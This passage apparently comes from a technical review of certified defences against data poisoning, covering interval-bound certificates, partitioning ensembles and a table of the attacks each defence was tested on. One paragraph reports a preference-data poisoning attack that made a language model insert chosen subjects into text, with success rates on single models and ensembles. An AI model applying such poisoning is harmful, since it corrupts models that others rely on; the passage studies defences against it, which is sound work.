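Partitioning requires many networks, but *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) certifies a single one. For each weight, it calculates an interval that contains every value the weight could reach in training under a permitted attack. If a prediction stays the same for all weights in those intervals, no permitted attack can change it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a similar framework that covers both attackers who make limited changes to examples and attackers who add arbitrary examples.

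The intervals widen quickly. If poisons could shift a weight by up to 0.001 at each step, the uncertainty would add up to 0.1 in either direction after 100 steps. The intervals can grow even faster in practice, because the bounds on each new gradient have to cover every weight value the current intervals allow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues write that the guarantees can become meaningless within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers had tested the method only on small networks. In April 2026 they still described partitioning as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

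Other recent work extends certificates to new kinds of models and data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies the step in which a developer adapts a pretrained model, and reports a certified accuracy of 92% on Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs. This figure isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 results, because a pretrained model already has useful features and needs few new examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts partitioning to networks of linked items, assigning each link and each label to exactly one part.

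### Which attacks the defences have faced

A certificate needs no attack to test it. Chen and colleagues computed theirs entirely on clean data, which they describe as common practice. For other defences, the choice of test attack matters a great deal:

| Defence | Poisons used in the test | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss check | Wrong labels, single update | Small MNIST network |
| Sphere and slab filters | Accuracy-degrading, designed to pass the filter | SVMs |
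| Nearest-neighbour filter | Accuracy-degrading, from pGAN | Networks for two classes of digits or shoes |
| Outlier filter in *Witches' Brew* | Aimed at single inputs | CIFAR-10 networks |
| Vote among 20 language models | Meant to insert chosen subjects into text | OLMo-1B |

The last row comes from *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). With 10% of the preference data manipulated, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time on a single model, depending on the subject and the randomness of the output, and at most 3% of the time on the ensemble. This suggests that partitioning can do much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee, but the attack wasn't designed to make the model worse in general.

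According to the 2022 survey by Cinà and colleagues, filters that look for outliers in a network's internal features have mostly been used against targeted attacks and hidden triggers. For attacks that degrade accuracy, the survey lists filters that use ordinary outlier detection or cluster the inputs and labels together. Sanitisation methods had mitigated every family of these attacks in the survey except one, which had no such method yet. Total gradient descent ascent, which Lu and colleagues published the same year, belongs to that family.
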